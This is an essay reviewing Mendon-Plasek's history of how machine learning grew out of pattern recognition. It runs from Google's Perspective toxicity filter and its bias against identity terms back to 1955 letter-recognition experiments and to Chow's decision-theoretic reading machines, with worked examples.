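# Aaron Mendon-Plasek's "Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning" and the history of early pattern recognition

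## The question the chapter asks, and the comment filter it starts from

Aaron Mendon-Plasek's *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (2020) is a chapter of academic history about where machine learning got its way of posing problems. In machine learning, engineers give a computer examples of a task and let it work out a procedure, instead of writing the procedure themselves. Mendon-Plasek traces its way of posing problems to pattern recognition, a field whose researchers from the 1950s onward built machines to sort images, signals and other data into classes. Many accounts instead treat machine learning as a subfield of artificial intelligence that matured around the turn of this century. Mendon-Plasek argues that pattern recognition researchers settled what counted as a good problem and what would pass for a solution, and that their habits later made it seem reasonable to let machines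 judge social questions.

The chapter, which is open access, came out in December 2020 as the second in Palgrave Macmillan's *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (2021), a collection edited by Jonathan Roberge and Michael Castelle. Mendon-Plasek was then in the history department at Columbia University and is now an assistant professor of history at Purdue. His Purdue University staff profile, *Aaron Mendon-Plasek*, lists a first degree in physics and astronomy as well as degrees in writing and history. The worry behind the chapter goes back to his doctoral work. The summary of his dissertation grant, ISERP's *Doctoral Dissertation Research*, opens with machine-made judgments in criminal justice, credit, welfare and hiring, then proposes to trace what engineers, funders and others had thought such systems could and should do.

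Optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of printed or handwritten characters by machine, was the pattern recognition field's standard example problem, and it illustrates the basic vocabulary. A classifier is a program that assigns each item to one of a set of categories. In OCR, it takes in an image and outputs the name of a letter. Its training data are the example images it learns from, and a label is the right answer attached to an example, in this case the letter's name. A feature is a value computed from the raw image, such as the number of separate blobs in it, and the classifier learns which feature values go with which label. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning, while unsupervised learning looks for groupings in unlabelled data.

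### Why the categories need a history

The chapter's subtitle is "Why It Became Thinkable and Preferable to Teach Machines to Judge the World", and both adjectives matter. Somebody first had to conceive of judgment as a kind of sorting that a machine could pick up from examples. Then some community had to like that idea better than the alternatives it had. Textbooks don't help with either point, Mendon-Plasek complains, because they introduce supervised and unsupervised learning as the self-evident way to divide up the subject. He wants to know why these categories became stable enough to look self-evident. (His answer runs through the 1960s, when researchers were struggling to compare their machines and to define their discipline.)

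Examples either come with answers or they don't, and that distinction would probably be just as sound if nobody had ever worked on pattern recognition. But its soundness doesn't explain why the field organised itself around it, since many sound distinctions never become chapter headings. A field that sorted learning machines by how serious their mistakes are, or by who has to live with the output, would have trained its students to notice other things.

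Mendon-Plasek starts from Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), a book about Thomas Hobbes, Robert Boyle and the beginnings of experimental science. Its best-known claim is that "solutions to the problem of knowledge are solutions to the problem of social order", meaning that a group can't agree on the facts without also agreeing on whose word counts and who gets to be a member. Mendon-Plasek applies this to engineers. He treats the technical question of how to tell whether one reading machine is better than another as connected to the professional question of whether pattern recognition deserves its own conferences, jobs and funding, so that an answer to either limits the answers available to the other.

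Mendon-Plasek takes his method from Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. In *Objectivity* (2007), they wrote the history of a scientific ideal by studying the images in scientific atlases and the practices behind them, building up from many small actions to the ideal. Mendon-Plasek does the same for "learning", following which features researchers picked, how they prepared their data, what they reported as success, and who paid for the work. The approach suits "learning" because researchers used the word in several senses at once, and a history of definitions would have to choose one. Close study of practice can show that a group shared certain habits, but showing that those habits spread and still shape systems built fifty years later takes another kind of evidence.

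### Google's Perspective

Mendon-Plasek opens with Perspective, a 2017 system from Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw that scores online comments for "toxicity" so that publishers can find the abusive ones. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. According to Mendon-Plasek, crowd workers (people who do small tasks online for pay) rated more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. At least ten workers rated each comment. The developers trained a neural network to reproduce the ratings, then used it in place of the workers to label all 63 million talk-page comments from 2004 to 2015.

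The numbers are right, but they belong to two separate labelling exercises. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected at least ten judgments on each of 115,737 comments, and their classifier then scored the 63 million. But they asked workers whether a comment contained "a personal attack or harassment". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used toxicity as the label in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, training on 127,820 comments and testing on another 31,866. These total just under 160,000, the size of the toxicity data set described in Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017), which also had ten raters per comment.

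This matters because Mendon-Plasek goes on to say that toxicity "is known by its imagined effect". That is true of a label defined by whether readers would leave, but much less true of a personal attack, which a person can point to in the text. The 63 million machine-made labels record personal attacks.

On another point, *Ex Machina* supports Mendon-Plasek's argument more than he acknowledges. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among workers. Even then, agreement was a modest 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They noted that a comment arguably has no single true class, and to test this idea they trained some models on the fraction of workers who saw an attack (0.7 if seven of ten did) and others on the majority verdict alone. The models trained on fractions, which preserved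 the workers' disagreement, did better in every pairing, even at predicting the majority verdict.

The trouble with Perspective surfaced in August 2017, when Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tested it on 14 sentences of her own. She had read a *Wired* feature that used the tool to rank American places by the toxicity of their commenters. "I am a man" scored 20%, while "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%. Engadget tried more sentences and got 77% for "I am a black trans woman with HIV" and 95% for "People will die if they kill Obamacare". Jigsaw replied that Perspective was a work in progress and that it expected false positives. Fortune (2017) warned that an automated moderation tool would probably bury any comment containing West's phrase, though Google then offered Perspective as an aid to human moderators and did not recommend it for automated moderation.

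*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, points out that the score reflects the model's confidence on an artificial mixture, half toxic and half not. It doesn't measure how many readers would object, or how strongly. The difference between the two sentences' scores is more informative than the 87 alone.

Dixon and colleagues traced the gap to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the data had too few harmless uses for the classifier to learn the difference. To fix this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and retrained the classifier. They chose the passages so that comments containing the affected words were toxic no more often than other comments of similar length. They assumed the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000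 confirmed this for 99.5%.

To measure the result they wrote sentence templates ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything"), filled them with identity terms to make 77,000 test sentences, and computed

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the model wrongly flags, FPRₜ is the same share for sentences containing the term *t*, and the sum runs over all the terms. A model that treated every term alike would score zero. The original model scored 74.13 and the repaired one 52.94. A control model, to which they had added the same amount of randomly chosen article text, came out at 77.72, so extra data alone was not what helped. Performance on ordinary comments hardly moved.

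Mendon-Plasek writes that the repair achieved the desired technical result, and that its justification was to bring the training data closer to social reality. He is a little generous about the result, since most of the measured disparity remained. The 2017 paper also justifies the repair differently, in terms of balance. People don't write like an encyclopaedia on a discussion page, so adding encyclopaedia prose arguably made the training data less like real comments. This rather strengthens his larger point that the engineers were fixing the machine's behaviour and chose whatever data would produce the behaviour they wanted.

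Complaints continued after the repair. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported a toxicity score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "a French man" in place of "a Black woman". Hartmann and colleagues collect similar findings, including that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English. They add that outsiders can't establish why, because Jigsaw never documented who the raters were.

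Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that service will end on 31 December and that there is now less demand for a standalone tool. West's experiment can already no longer be repeated exactly, because Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without letting users pin a version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored one well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

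### Three terms for what the filter needs

Mendon-Plasek coins three terms from this case, then applies them to the 1950s. Neither Jigsaw's engineers nor the early researchers used these terms.

*Contextual significance* is the idea that what matters in the data depends on context and has to be learned from experience. The same word can drive a person out of one conversation and pass unnoticed in another, and "gay" means something different in a taunt than in a self-description. A toxicity classifier has to tell these uses apart. Mendon-Plasek is right to describe this as something Perspective needs, since Perspective does it only in a limited sense. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately left out the author's past behaviour and the surrounding discussion, partly so that anyone could test the model by typing in a sentence. Perspective likewise scores each text in isolation. The only context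 it uses is the neighbouring words, so a message containing a slur gets the same score whether it comes from a stranger or a friend.

*Contextual robustness* is his term for continuing to classify correctly when new data differ from anything seen before. People invent new insults, and a filter trained only on old ones soon becomes useless. West's sentences show the opposite failure, in which the filter misjudges harmless remarks because similar ones were scarce in the training data. According to Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's model had done well on its test data and the team had audited the raters' labels, but users found the problem. A test set drawn from the same pool as the training data tends to lack the same kinds of examples. The repair has a similar weakness. Dixon and colleagues based it on a handmade list of 51 identity terms, so it would not help a group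 missing from the list.

The third term, *ignorance-as-generality*, means treating the lack of an explicit definition as an advantage, because the system can then adapt to more cases. Perspective's project manager told *PC Magazine* in 2019 that the team did not want a central definition of good and bad comments. Mendon-Plasek takes the vagueness to be deliberate. On his reading, if the team leaves "toxic" undefined and thousands of people rate comments by their own standards, the classifier may respond to differences of race, gender, class or nationality that no one writing rules would have foreseen.

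The later use of Perspective suggests that this kind of generality is easy to overrate. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and also likely to make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the instructions to raters let either be enough. Researchers then used this loosely defined score for hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best match with human coders' judgments of incivility was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People could apply the score to almost anything, but that didn't guarantee it measured what they had in mind.

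Mendon-Plasek says the strategy "may rightly give us pause" in high-stakes decisions, but that its advantages are easier to see in low-stakes ones, such as OCR. He doesn't say how to tell the two apart, or which kind of decision a comment filter makes. OCR and comment filtering may also differ in more than their stakes. People can nearly always agree afterwards on what a printed letter was, so they can identify a machine's errors even if it has no definition of the letter A. The Wikipedia raters often could not agree on whether a comment was an attack, even though they were all asked the same question about it.

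## 1955 and after: from telling A from O to a general idea of judgment

Mendon-Plasek traces the habits behind Perspective to a session on "learning machines" at a Los Angeles computer conference in March 1955. Two of the speakers, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, worked at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT ran with money from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Their papers in the *Proceedings of the 1955 Western Joint Computer Conference* (1955) describe a single project, with Selfridge setting out the idea and Dinneen the programming. The project had grown out of lunchtime and after-hours meetings. They wanted a computer to recognise block capitals however someone drew them, and they worked mostly with A and O. Dinneen stressed that they were studying how a reading machine might work, not trying to build an efficient one.

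### From a grid to a number

Selfridge and Dinneen proposed to put each image through a series of simple operations that would reduce it to a number. They hoped that, with the right operations, nearly all A's would produce the same number. Selfridge rejected the more obvious method of comparing each image with stored templates because A's vary in size, position, tilt, thickness of line and the angle between the uprights, so the computer would need too many templates.

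Each image was a grid of 90 by 90 cells, with 1 for black and 0 for white. It went into the laboratory's Memory Test Computer from tape, as 540 numbers that each stood for 15 cells. (Mendon-Plasek speaks of letters printed on paper, but Dinneen mentions no scanner.)

The averaging operation cleans up the image. For each cell, the program counts the 1s in the 5 by 5 square centred on it. The cell becomes 1 if the count is at least a threshold, T, and 0 otherwise. When Dinneen set T at 5, stray specks vanished and small holes filled in, but the letter got thicker. Higher thresholds thinned the strokes. On one A, a threshold of 15 isolated the corner point and the two junctions.

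Edging picks out the places where the image is lopsided. It leaves 0s alone. For each 1, the program goes round the surrounding 7 by 7 square, and whenever it meets another 1 it checks the three cells on the opposite side, at the same distance from the centre. If all three are 0, the score goes up, by 2 close to the centre and by 1 in the outermost ring. In the middle of a straight stroke there is black on both sides and the score stays low. At the end of a stroke there is black on one side only. The cell survives if its score is greater than

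T = (j/8) · N

where N is now the number of other 1s in the square and j is a setting from 0 to 8.

Selfridge's own example was a square. The grids below are a simplified illustration of the same idea and don't come from the 1955 papers. Dots stand for 0s, and both operations use a 3 by 3 square.

```
input              after averaging    after edging
. . . . . . . 1    . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
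. . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
. 1 1 1 1 1 . .    . 1 1 1 1 1 . .    . 1 . . . 1 . .
. 1 1 1 1 1 . .    . 1 1 1 1 1 . .    . . . . . . . .
. 1 1 . 1 1 . .    . 1 1 1 1 1 . .    . . . . . . . .
. 1 1 1 1 1 . .    . 1 1 1 1 1 . .    . . . . . . . .
. 1 1 1 1 1 . .    . 1 1 1 1 1 . .    . 1 . . . 1 . .
. . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
```

The averaging threshold here is 4. The speck at top right is the only 1 in its 3 by 3 square, so it is removed. The hole has eight 1s around it, so it is filled in. Each corner of the big square has exactly four 1s in its 3 by 3 square, counting itself, so it stays. For edging, each remaining 1 scores a point for every black neighbour that has only white opposite it. Cells inside the square score 0, cells along the sides score 1 and corner cells score 3. Keeping only the scores above 1 leaves four separate patches.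 Selfridge and Dinneen called such patches blobs, and the number of blobs is the feature. Triangles have only three corners, so this sequence of operations can tell them from squares.

A blob count can't tell a C from a U, as Selfridge pointed out, because a U may be just a C turned through 90 degrees. Neither operation favours a direction, so turning the image only turns the result. If S is any sequence of these operations and R is a quarter turn, then

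blobs(S(R(C))) = blobs(R(S(C))) = blobs(S(C))

This holds for sequences of any length, and no number of labelled examples would help. The same insensitivity to direction is useful when an A is slightly tilted.

The runs achieved modest results. Dinneen concluded that some A's could be reduced to five blobs, presumably the apex, the two feet and the two ends of the crossbar. He showed an O reduced to its outline but gave no blob count for it. The program for counting blobs was still a proposal, so he could not say how often the method told an A from an O. Mendon-Plasek says in a note that the system counted blobs to distinguish the two letters, which describes the plan better than the results. Later in the chapter, he acknowledges that learning letters from data was still largely an aspiration in the early 1960s.

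The work was also slow. Averaging took about 20 seconds a letter and edging took two minutes. Selfridge's sequence for the square, one averaging and two edgings, would take more than four minutes an image, or over seven hours for a hundred letters. Dinneen thanked Miss B. Jensen and Mrs. M. Kannel for programming and operating the machine.

The learning was also still only planned. Selfridge intended to give the computer a few random sequences of operations and a supply of letters, telling it which letter each one was. For each sequence, the computer would tally the blob counts letter by letter. It would drop sequences whose tallies were spread evenly over many counts, since these carried no information, and keep those whose tallies peaked at different counts for different letters. It would then make new sequences that resembled the good ones. For example, if edging had often followed averaging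 in the successful sequences, it would often do so in the new ones. Selfridge claimed only that this method should work better than ignoring what had already worked.

### No ideal A

Dinneen defined a pattern as an equivalence class, the set of all images that cause the same output in the machine. If the only outputs are yes and no, all the images that produce a no form one pattern. The definition doesn't require an ideal A of which real A's are imperfect copies. Mendon-Plasek emphasizes this and connects it with Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that the things we call by one name may share no single feature.

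Under this definition alone, though, the machine cannot be wrong. If an A and a coffee stain produce the same output, they belong to the same pattern. Dinneen avoided this problem by adding that, at this stage, the designer decides what belongs to a class, so the task was to make the machine's classes match the designer's. He and Selfridge also expected almost all A's to reduce to the same number or set of numbers, which would be a common feature, though an obscure one. Wittgenstein's point therefore fits Dinneen's definition better than it fits the machine he hoped to build.

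Selfridge described pattern recognition as extracting the significant features from a background of irrelevant detail. He said that what counts as significant depends on context, and illustrated this with the words THE CAT, drawn so that one ambiguous shape serves as both the H and the A. He added that people learn from experience what a context implies, and that "experience alone affects the kind of thing we regard as significant." He suggested that people usually distinguish themselves from machines by this ability to learn what matters, but he did not think the distinction valid. Mendon-Plasek builds his idea of contextual significance on this passage.

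The proposed machine would have done much less than the passage describes. It would take letters one at a time, so it could not have used the rest of the word to read the ambiguous shape. It also would not have relied on experience alone, since the designers had supplied the operations and, as Selfridge admitted, already had in mind some of what these should do. Walter Pitts, a mathematician of the nervous system who commented on the session, said that Selfridge and Dinneen had deliberately imitated what physiologists knew about vision. Some cells in the retina, for example, respond in opposite ways to light at the centre of their field and light at its edge, which has much the same effect as edging. The machine could use experience to choose between sequences of the supplied operations, but not to add an operation that detected direction.

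This also helps clarify who is ignorant in what Mendon-Plasek calls ignorance-as-generality. Selfridge wanted the computer to start with no knowledge of the things it would be shown. The people labelling the letters could recognize an A but couldn't write down how they did it. Selfridge ended his paper by insisting that anyone who wants a computer to do a job must specify the job precisely enough. The session's chairman, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, took the stricter view that machines could be said to "think" only as far as their designers had worked through every situation that might arise.

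### Chess at the same session

Allen Newell, also of RAND, presented a design for a chess program. The program would start with the rules of chess, and in principle it could find the best move by following every continuation to the end of the game. There are far too many continuations for that, so Newell proposed a large collection of rules of thumb. The program would use them to set goals (attack this bishop with that rook), break these into smaller goals, predict the opponent's likely replies, and stop searching once a move looked good enough. The part he described in detail did no learning, though he was convinced that a machine would have to learn in order to play well.

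Mendon-Plasek sees in these papers the beginnings of two different research temperaments. The problems do differ, because winning at chess is exactly defined, though hard to achieve, while the letter A has no comparable definition. But the speakers' interests overlapped. Selfridge used chess as an example of pattern recognition, in which all positions are sorted into those from which White can force a win and the rest. He argued that anyone who could recognise the winning positions would win. Newell counted recognising a good position among his four main problems.

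Nearly thirty years later Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, described how pattern recognition and artificial intelligence had separated. Researchers in pattern recognition used continuous variables, treated recognition as the typical task, stressed learning and drew on neurophysiology. Those in artificial intelligence wrote programs that manipulated symbols, concentrated on solving problems and drew on psychology. By 1965 the separation was nearly complete, with pattern recognition in electrical engineering departments and artificial intelligence in computer science. A decision in 1971 barred pure pattern recognition papers from the main international AI conference. Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history.

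Mendon-Plasek uses this scheme to place Selfridge and Dinneen on the side of continuous variables, but they don't fit there very well. Their images consisted of 0s and 1s, and their features came from short programs, although the planned tallies of blob counts were statistical. Accounts also differ on when distinct communities formed. Newell remembered one big, rather chaotic scientific community that lasted into the early 1960s, whereas Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, describes overlapping communities that were already distinct by the mid-1950s.

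A third community was cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Selfridge had been an assistant to Norbert Wiener, its best-known figure, and had copyedited a draft of Wiener's book on the subject. Mendon-Plasek borrows from the historian Andrew Pickering the idea that cyberneticians saw the world as full of black boxes, things you can act on and get a response from but never see inside. Similarly, Selfridge and Dinneen didn't need to know what an A really is as long as a machine could learn a class that worked. Mendon-Plasek thinks pattern recognition differed from cybernetics in prizing knowledge in the form of classification. A letter reader has done its job once it has produced a label, whereas a thermostat acts on a room and then responds to the result. The black-box comparison is also limited because Selfridge and Dinneen took their operations partly from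 what physiologists had found inside the eye.

### Thinkable, then preferable

Mendon-Plasek argues that machine judgment became conceivable because classification came to stand in for significance as a whole. The 1955 papers support him. Selfridge described sorting data into "classes of equivalent significance". If seeing what matters in an image means putting it in the right class, an engineer can start by looking for measurable features that correlate with the classes people use.

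Mendon-Plasek adds that pattern recognition could, "by definition", reproduce any classification people make of a finite collection of images. That is true, but so could a list of the images and their labels, which would not help classify a new image. A 90 by 90 grid allows 2 to the power 8,100 possible images, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so people have labelled almost none of them. Experiments are needed to show whether a learned class extends to new images, and Selfridge and Dinneen had not yet done them.

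Mendon-Plasek argues that learning became preferable because a learned classifier could act where nobody could list all the inputs or state the rules that governed them. He quotes Leonard Uhr, who wrote in 1968 that researchers didn't understand their problem well enough to program suitable features in advance. This can't be the whole explanation, because in his chess paper Newell also described a problem whose possible solutions nobody could enumerate, and he responded with rules of thumb. Learning was attractive for recognizing letters because anyone who could read could supply the right answers.

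Customers did not share the preference, at least at first. Mary Elizabeth Stevens, who surveyed the field for the US National Bureau of Standards, reported in 1961 that reading machines still needed consistently clean input and treated each size and style of a character as a separate character. J. Rabinow, whom Mendon-Plasek also quotes, thought a machine that taught itself to read would be fun to build, but wrote in 1968 that nobody had ever asked his firm for one. Most businesses used one prescribed typeface, and five or ten were usually more than enough for the rest.

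Researchers' claims for the method were much broader. In 1969 John Munson of the Stanford Research Institute, who had tried to make a computer read handwritten program sheets, wrote that what people call "the" character-recognition problem or "the" problem of analysing electrocardiograms is really a family of problems. Every new application or choice of settings adds another, he wrote, so there are "literally an infinity of problems". Mendon-Plasek takes this as a sign of the ambition to handle any decision at all. The quoted words fit a more cautious reading at least as well. If every application is a new problem, success with one typeface or one group of writers is rather weak evidence of success with the next.

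Donald MacKay, a British physicist and neuroscientist, stated this limit more sharply in the same conference volume. He argued that a pattern is always a pattern for some agent that has something to do, and that a recognition problem is "always ill-defined" until someone has specified the kind of agent and what it can do. Two people's 7s are the same to a postal sorter but different to a handwriting expert who wants to know which of them wrote a letter. MacKay did not think this made patterns subjective, and once the purpose is fixed, the sorter or the expert can still be wrong. Mendon-Plasek says that researchers of the time considered a narrow purpose a virtue, since people came to trust a machine by using it repeatedly on one well-defined task. On this view, the procedure for making classifiers is general, but a finished classifier is tied to its job. Using it for another job, as researchers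 did when they used Perspective's toxicity score to measure political incivility, requires a new justification.

### From letters to social questions

Mendon-Plasek writes that theoretically minded researchers saw little difference between looking for patterns in nature and looking for them in society. He adds that if a machine could match human classifications of a letter, a tank, a fingerprint or a population, then machines could make social judgments. Much of the chapter's relevance to the present depends on this step, and his evidence for it is thin.

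The endnote to that sentence lists recent work on the harm that computer systems do to vulnerable people, but cites nobody from the pattern recognition of the 1950s or 1960s. He gives no source for the most political task he attributes to the field, identifying unstable governments during the Cold War. One of his categories of applications is "social and scientific judgment, data processing, and surveillance", but the examples are bacteria colonies, spectra, tank images, maintenance schedules, fingerprints and speech. Whether two fingerprints match is not itself a social question, even though a match can send someone to prison.

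The plans and systems for reading Army finance forms, student records for the Chicago Board of Education and driver's licence applications in Michigan are better documented. These did bring pattern recognition into institutions that make decisions about people. But in Mendon-Plasek's account, the machines read the characters on the forms, and he gives no sign that they also decided who should get a licence.

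The 1955 session doesn't supply the missing step either. George Miller, a Harvard psychologist who commented alongside Pitts, discussed the machines as models of psychological functions such as recognising an object or solving a problem. The nearest anyone came to proposing a machine for a position of authority was a joke by Pitts. Two other Lincoln Laboratory researchers, W. A. Clark and B. G. Farley, had described a network of 16 simple elements that learned to tell two input patterns apart, and Pitts accused them of secretly planning "a cheaper and more efficient substitute for Generals of the Air Force". People there could evidently imagine machine judgment, but nobody argued for it.

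The chapter does establish that the method would allow the step. The mathematics of a classifier would be the same if someone replaced the label "A" with "unstable government", and researchers who spoke of an infinity of problems had not excluded social ones. MacKay's condition would still apply, because a government that looks unstable to a foreign investor may not look so to a general planning a coup. To show that researchers took the step, a historian would need to find them recommending such a label or building a machine to assign it. Mendon-Plasek's 2023 article connects learning programs with political judgement more directly, through a group of researchers working between 1950 and 1953.

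## 1957 to 1973: comparing machines and defining a discipline

Mendon-Plasek argues that by the 1960s pattern recognition researchers faced two crises. They had no reliable way to tell whose machine was better, and they could not say what made their work a discipline distinct from statistics, cybernetics or artificial intelligence. In his abstract, he says they resolved both by dividing learning into supervised and unsupervised and by adopting statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty by weighing how bad each possible mistake would be.

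### What 80% means

Munson's project on handwritten programs shows most clearly how hard it was to compare machines. His group, with funding from the US Army and Navy, wanted programmers to be able to write Fortran, an early programming language, on paper and have a computer run it. A TV camera turned each character into a grid of 24 by 24 black or white cells. Twelve people wrote out the Fortran character set three times each, and the system learned from these 36 alphabets. Munson tested it on the writing of four other people, and it got 80% of the characters right. He thought it might reach 85%, or at best perhaps 90%.

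The test was fair, since none of the training data came from the four, but the result was far from useful. If mistakes occur at random, a system that reads 80% of characters correctly will get a 20-character line right about once in 87 lines. At 99%, it would get about four lines in five right. Munson hoped to reach 99% by having the system list several guesses for each character, with a confidence for each, and using the rules of Fortran to choose among them. For example, the second character in the command GO TO must be the letter O, not a zero.

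Munson warned that such percentages mean little by themselves. He divided the work into five stages (preparing the data, getting them into the machine, preprocessing, classification and the use of context) and pointed out that a change in one stage alters what the others have to do. Rabinow, whose firm built reading machines, made a similar point about cleaning up images. A machine that removes specks before it has identified the character will sometimes do harm, because a speck may be a full stop rather than dirt.

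The proceedings that carried Munson's result also included a paper by Groner, a RAND researcher, who reported about 90 to 95% accuracy for a system that read hand-printed symbols. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Groner's users drew with a light pen and the computer could follow each stroke as they made it, while Munson's computer had only the finished marks on paper.

Mendon-Plasek adds that two data sets could give opposite feature values to the same class. Suppose the programmers at one laboratory put a slash through zero and those at another put it through the letter O. A program that had learned the first convention perfectly would get both characters wrong at the second laboratory. (His endnote on this point refers back to Selfridge's C and U, but they illustrate a different problem, in which two classes share one feature value.) Few projects had money for common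 tests unless a sponsor demanded them. Munson's *Computer Recognition of Hand-printed Text* did more than most, describing two large files of hand-printed characters and reporting how legible they were. Legibility matters because a score of 80% is much more impressive on characters that people also misread.

Commercial firms could largely avoid these questions. As late as 1968, their machines read typed text by comparing each character with fixed templates, or "masks". Rabinow's customers had never asked for a machine that taught itself, and they mostly needed only a few typefaces. The Post Office handled more variety, but Rabinow doubted that learning would help there either, because each envelope has too few characters to learn from and is unrelated to the next. Buyers also often cared more about cost than accuracy.

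### Putting a price on mistakes

Abraham Wald, who fled Austria for the United States in 1938 and taught at Columbia University, developed statistical decision theory for statisticians before he died in a plane crash in 1950. He treated a statistical problem as a game between an experimenter and Nature. Nature chooses the probability distribution that the data come from. The experimenter can't see the distribution and must choose a decision function, a rule that determines, for every possible run of observations, whether to take another observation or stop and accept a particular conclusion. A loss function measures how bad each decision would be under each possible distribution, and the average loss is called the risk.

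The experimenter wants the risk to be low. Wald conceded that Nature can hardly want it to be high, but he thought it reasonable to play as if it did, since the experimenter doesn't know what Nature has chosen. (A quotation in Mendon-Plasek's notes has the experimenter trying to "maximize the risk", presumably a misprint for "minimize", since the game makes no sense otherwise.)

In 1957 C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, applied the theory to reading machines in a paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Mendon-Plasek inserts the word "optical" when he quotes Chow on the recognition problem, but Chow's practical example was a machine for characters printed in magnetic ink. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the machine sampled the signal at several points to get a list of voltages. Poor printing and electrical noise made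 the voltages vary from one 4 to the next, so the machine had to calculate how probable the observed voltages would be for each possible character.

Chow pointed out that some misreadings are worse than others. Registering a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than registering it as a 9, presumably because somebody would notice an asterisk in the middle of a number. He also let the machine reject a character it was unsure of. His rule was to choose the decision *d* that minimises

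Σᵢ L(d, i) · P(i | x)

where *x* is the measured signal, P(i | x) is the probability that the character is *i* given that signal, L(d, i) is the cost of decision *d* when the character really is *i*, and the sum runs over all the characters.

In an invented example, the signal gives a probability of 0.6 that the character is a 4 and 0.4 that it is a 9. The penalty is 10 for a misreading, 1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading.

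| Decision | Cost if it is a 4 | Cost if it is a 9 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 4 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Report 9 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine rejects the character even though it is probably a 4. With these costs, the machine should name a character only when the probability of being right is above 0.9. Chow's paper defines this threshold as the cost of a misreading minus the cost of a rejection, divided by the cost of a misreading minus the cost of a correct reading, which here is (10 − 1)/(10 − 0) = 0.9.

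The same arithmetic can compare two machines. Suppose that, out of every 100 characters, machine A misreads 2 and rejects 1, while machine B misreads an average of 0.5 and rejects 10. At the costs in the table, 100 characters cost 21 with A and 15 with B, so B is better even though it reads fewer characters correctly. If a rejection cost 3, the totals would be 23 and 35, and A would be better. Chow's method can therefore compare two machines once the user has set the costs and run both machines on the same characters. It could not have helped anyone compare Munson's 80% with Groner's 90 to 95%, because their test data were so different.

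Chow also replaced Wald's assumption of a hostile Nature with a Bayesian approach, in which the designer knew how often each character turned up and planned for that mix instead of the most damaging one. The designer also had to know how the voltages varied for each character, and Chow admitted that realistic figures were hard to get. His two worked examples used noise with a mathematically convenient form, and he reported no trials of a machine. He suggested that one practical approach would be to design the typeface carefully and control the printing, which is close to what Rabinow's customers were doing.

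In one of Chow's cases, the noise at each sampling point is independent and follows a bell curve. The best machine then stores one ideal signal for each character and measures how far the input departs from it, giving less weight to the points where the signal usually varies most. This is still a template method, though a more refined one, and it involves no learning.

### Learning as estimation

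The statistics that Chow took as given could instead come from examples. Abramson and Braverman (1962), in *Learning to recognize patterns in a random environment*, described learning as using earlier observations to find the patterns' statistical characteristics, in order to minimize the probability of error. They meant this to apply equally to images, sounds and electromagnetic signals. According to Mendon-Plasek, they described everything in supervised learning but did not use the word "supervised".

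A small example, again invented, shows the idea. A machine takes a single measurement of each digit, say the amount of ink. It starts from a guess that 4s average 10 and that 9s do too, and gives this guess the weight of one example. Then it receives three digits labelled 4, which measure 13, 14 and 15. Its new estimate for 4s is

(10 + 13 + 14 + 15) / 4 = 13

Three digits labelled 9 measure 17, 18 and 19, and the same calculation changes the estimated average for 9s to 16. An unlabelled digit then measures 13. If 4s and 9s are equally common, and the measurements for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the probability that this digit is a 4 is about 0.71. That figure allows for the uncertainty in estimates made from only three examples. Given the costs in the table, the machine should reject the digit. After hundreds of examples, averaging 14 for 4s and 18 for 9s, the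 probability for the same digit would be about 0.95, and the machine should report a 4. The decision rule is the same in both cases, but the estimates are more precise in the second.

By 1964 researchers were contrasting this supervised problem with a "nonsupervised" one, in which the categories are not known beforehand. Mendon-Plasek relies here on a 1969 paper by P. Cooper on nonsupervised learning. Without labels, the machine in the example would receive only the numbers 13, 14, 15, 17, 18 and 19. It might divide them into two groups and estimate an average for each, but it could not determine which group people call 4.

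Both kinds of learning begin after someone has decided what to measure. Abramson and Braverman explicitly set that question aside, and Chow's method works the same way whatever the measurements are. Mendon-Plasek thinks this neutrality helped the mathematics spread, which is plausible, since people working on radar and on handwriting could share it without agreeing on features. But the mathematics also left out much of what he calls contextual significance. Selfridge had at least proposed having the computer search for useful sequences of operations. In the statistical version, engineers again made that choice, and one of them, D. Brick, wrote in 1969 that it tended to rest on "intuition, personal feelings, and preferences".

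### Builders, theorists and the search for a discipline

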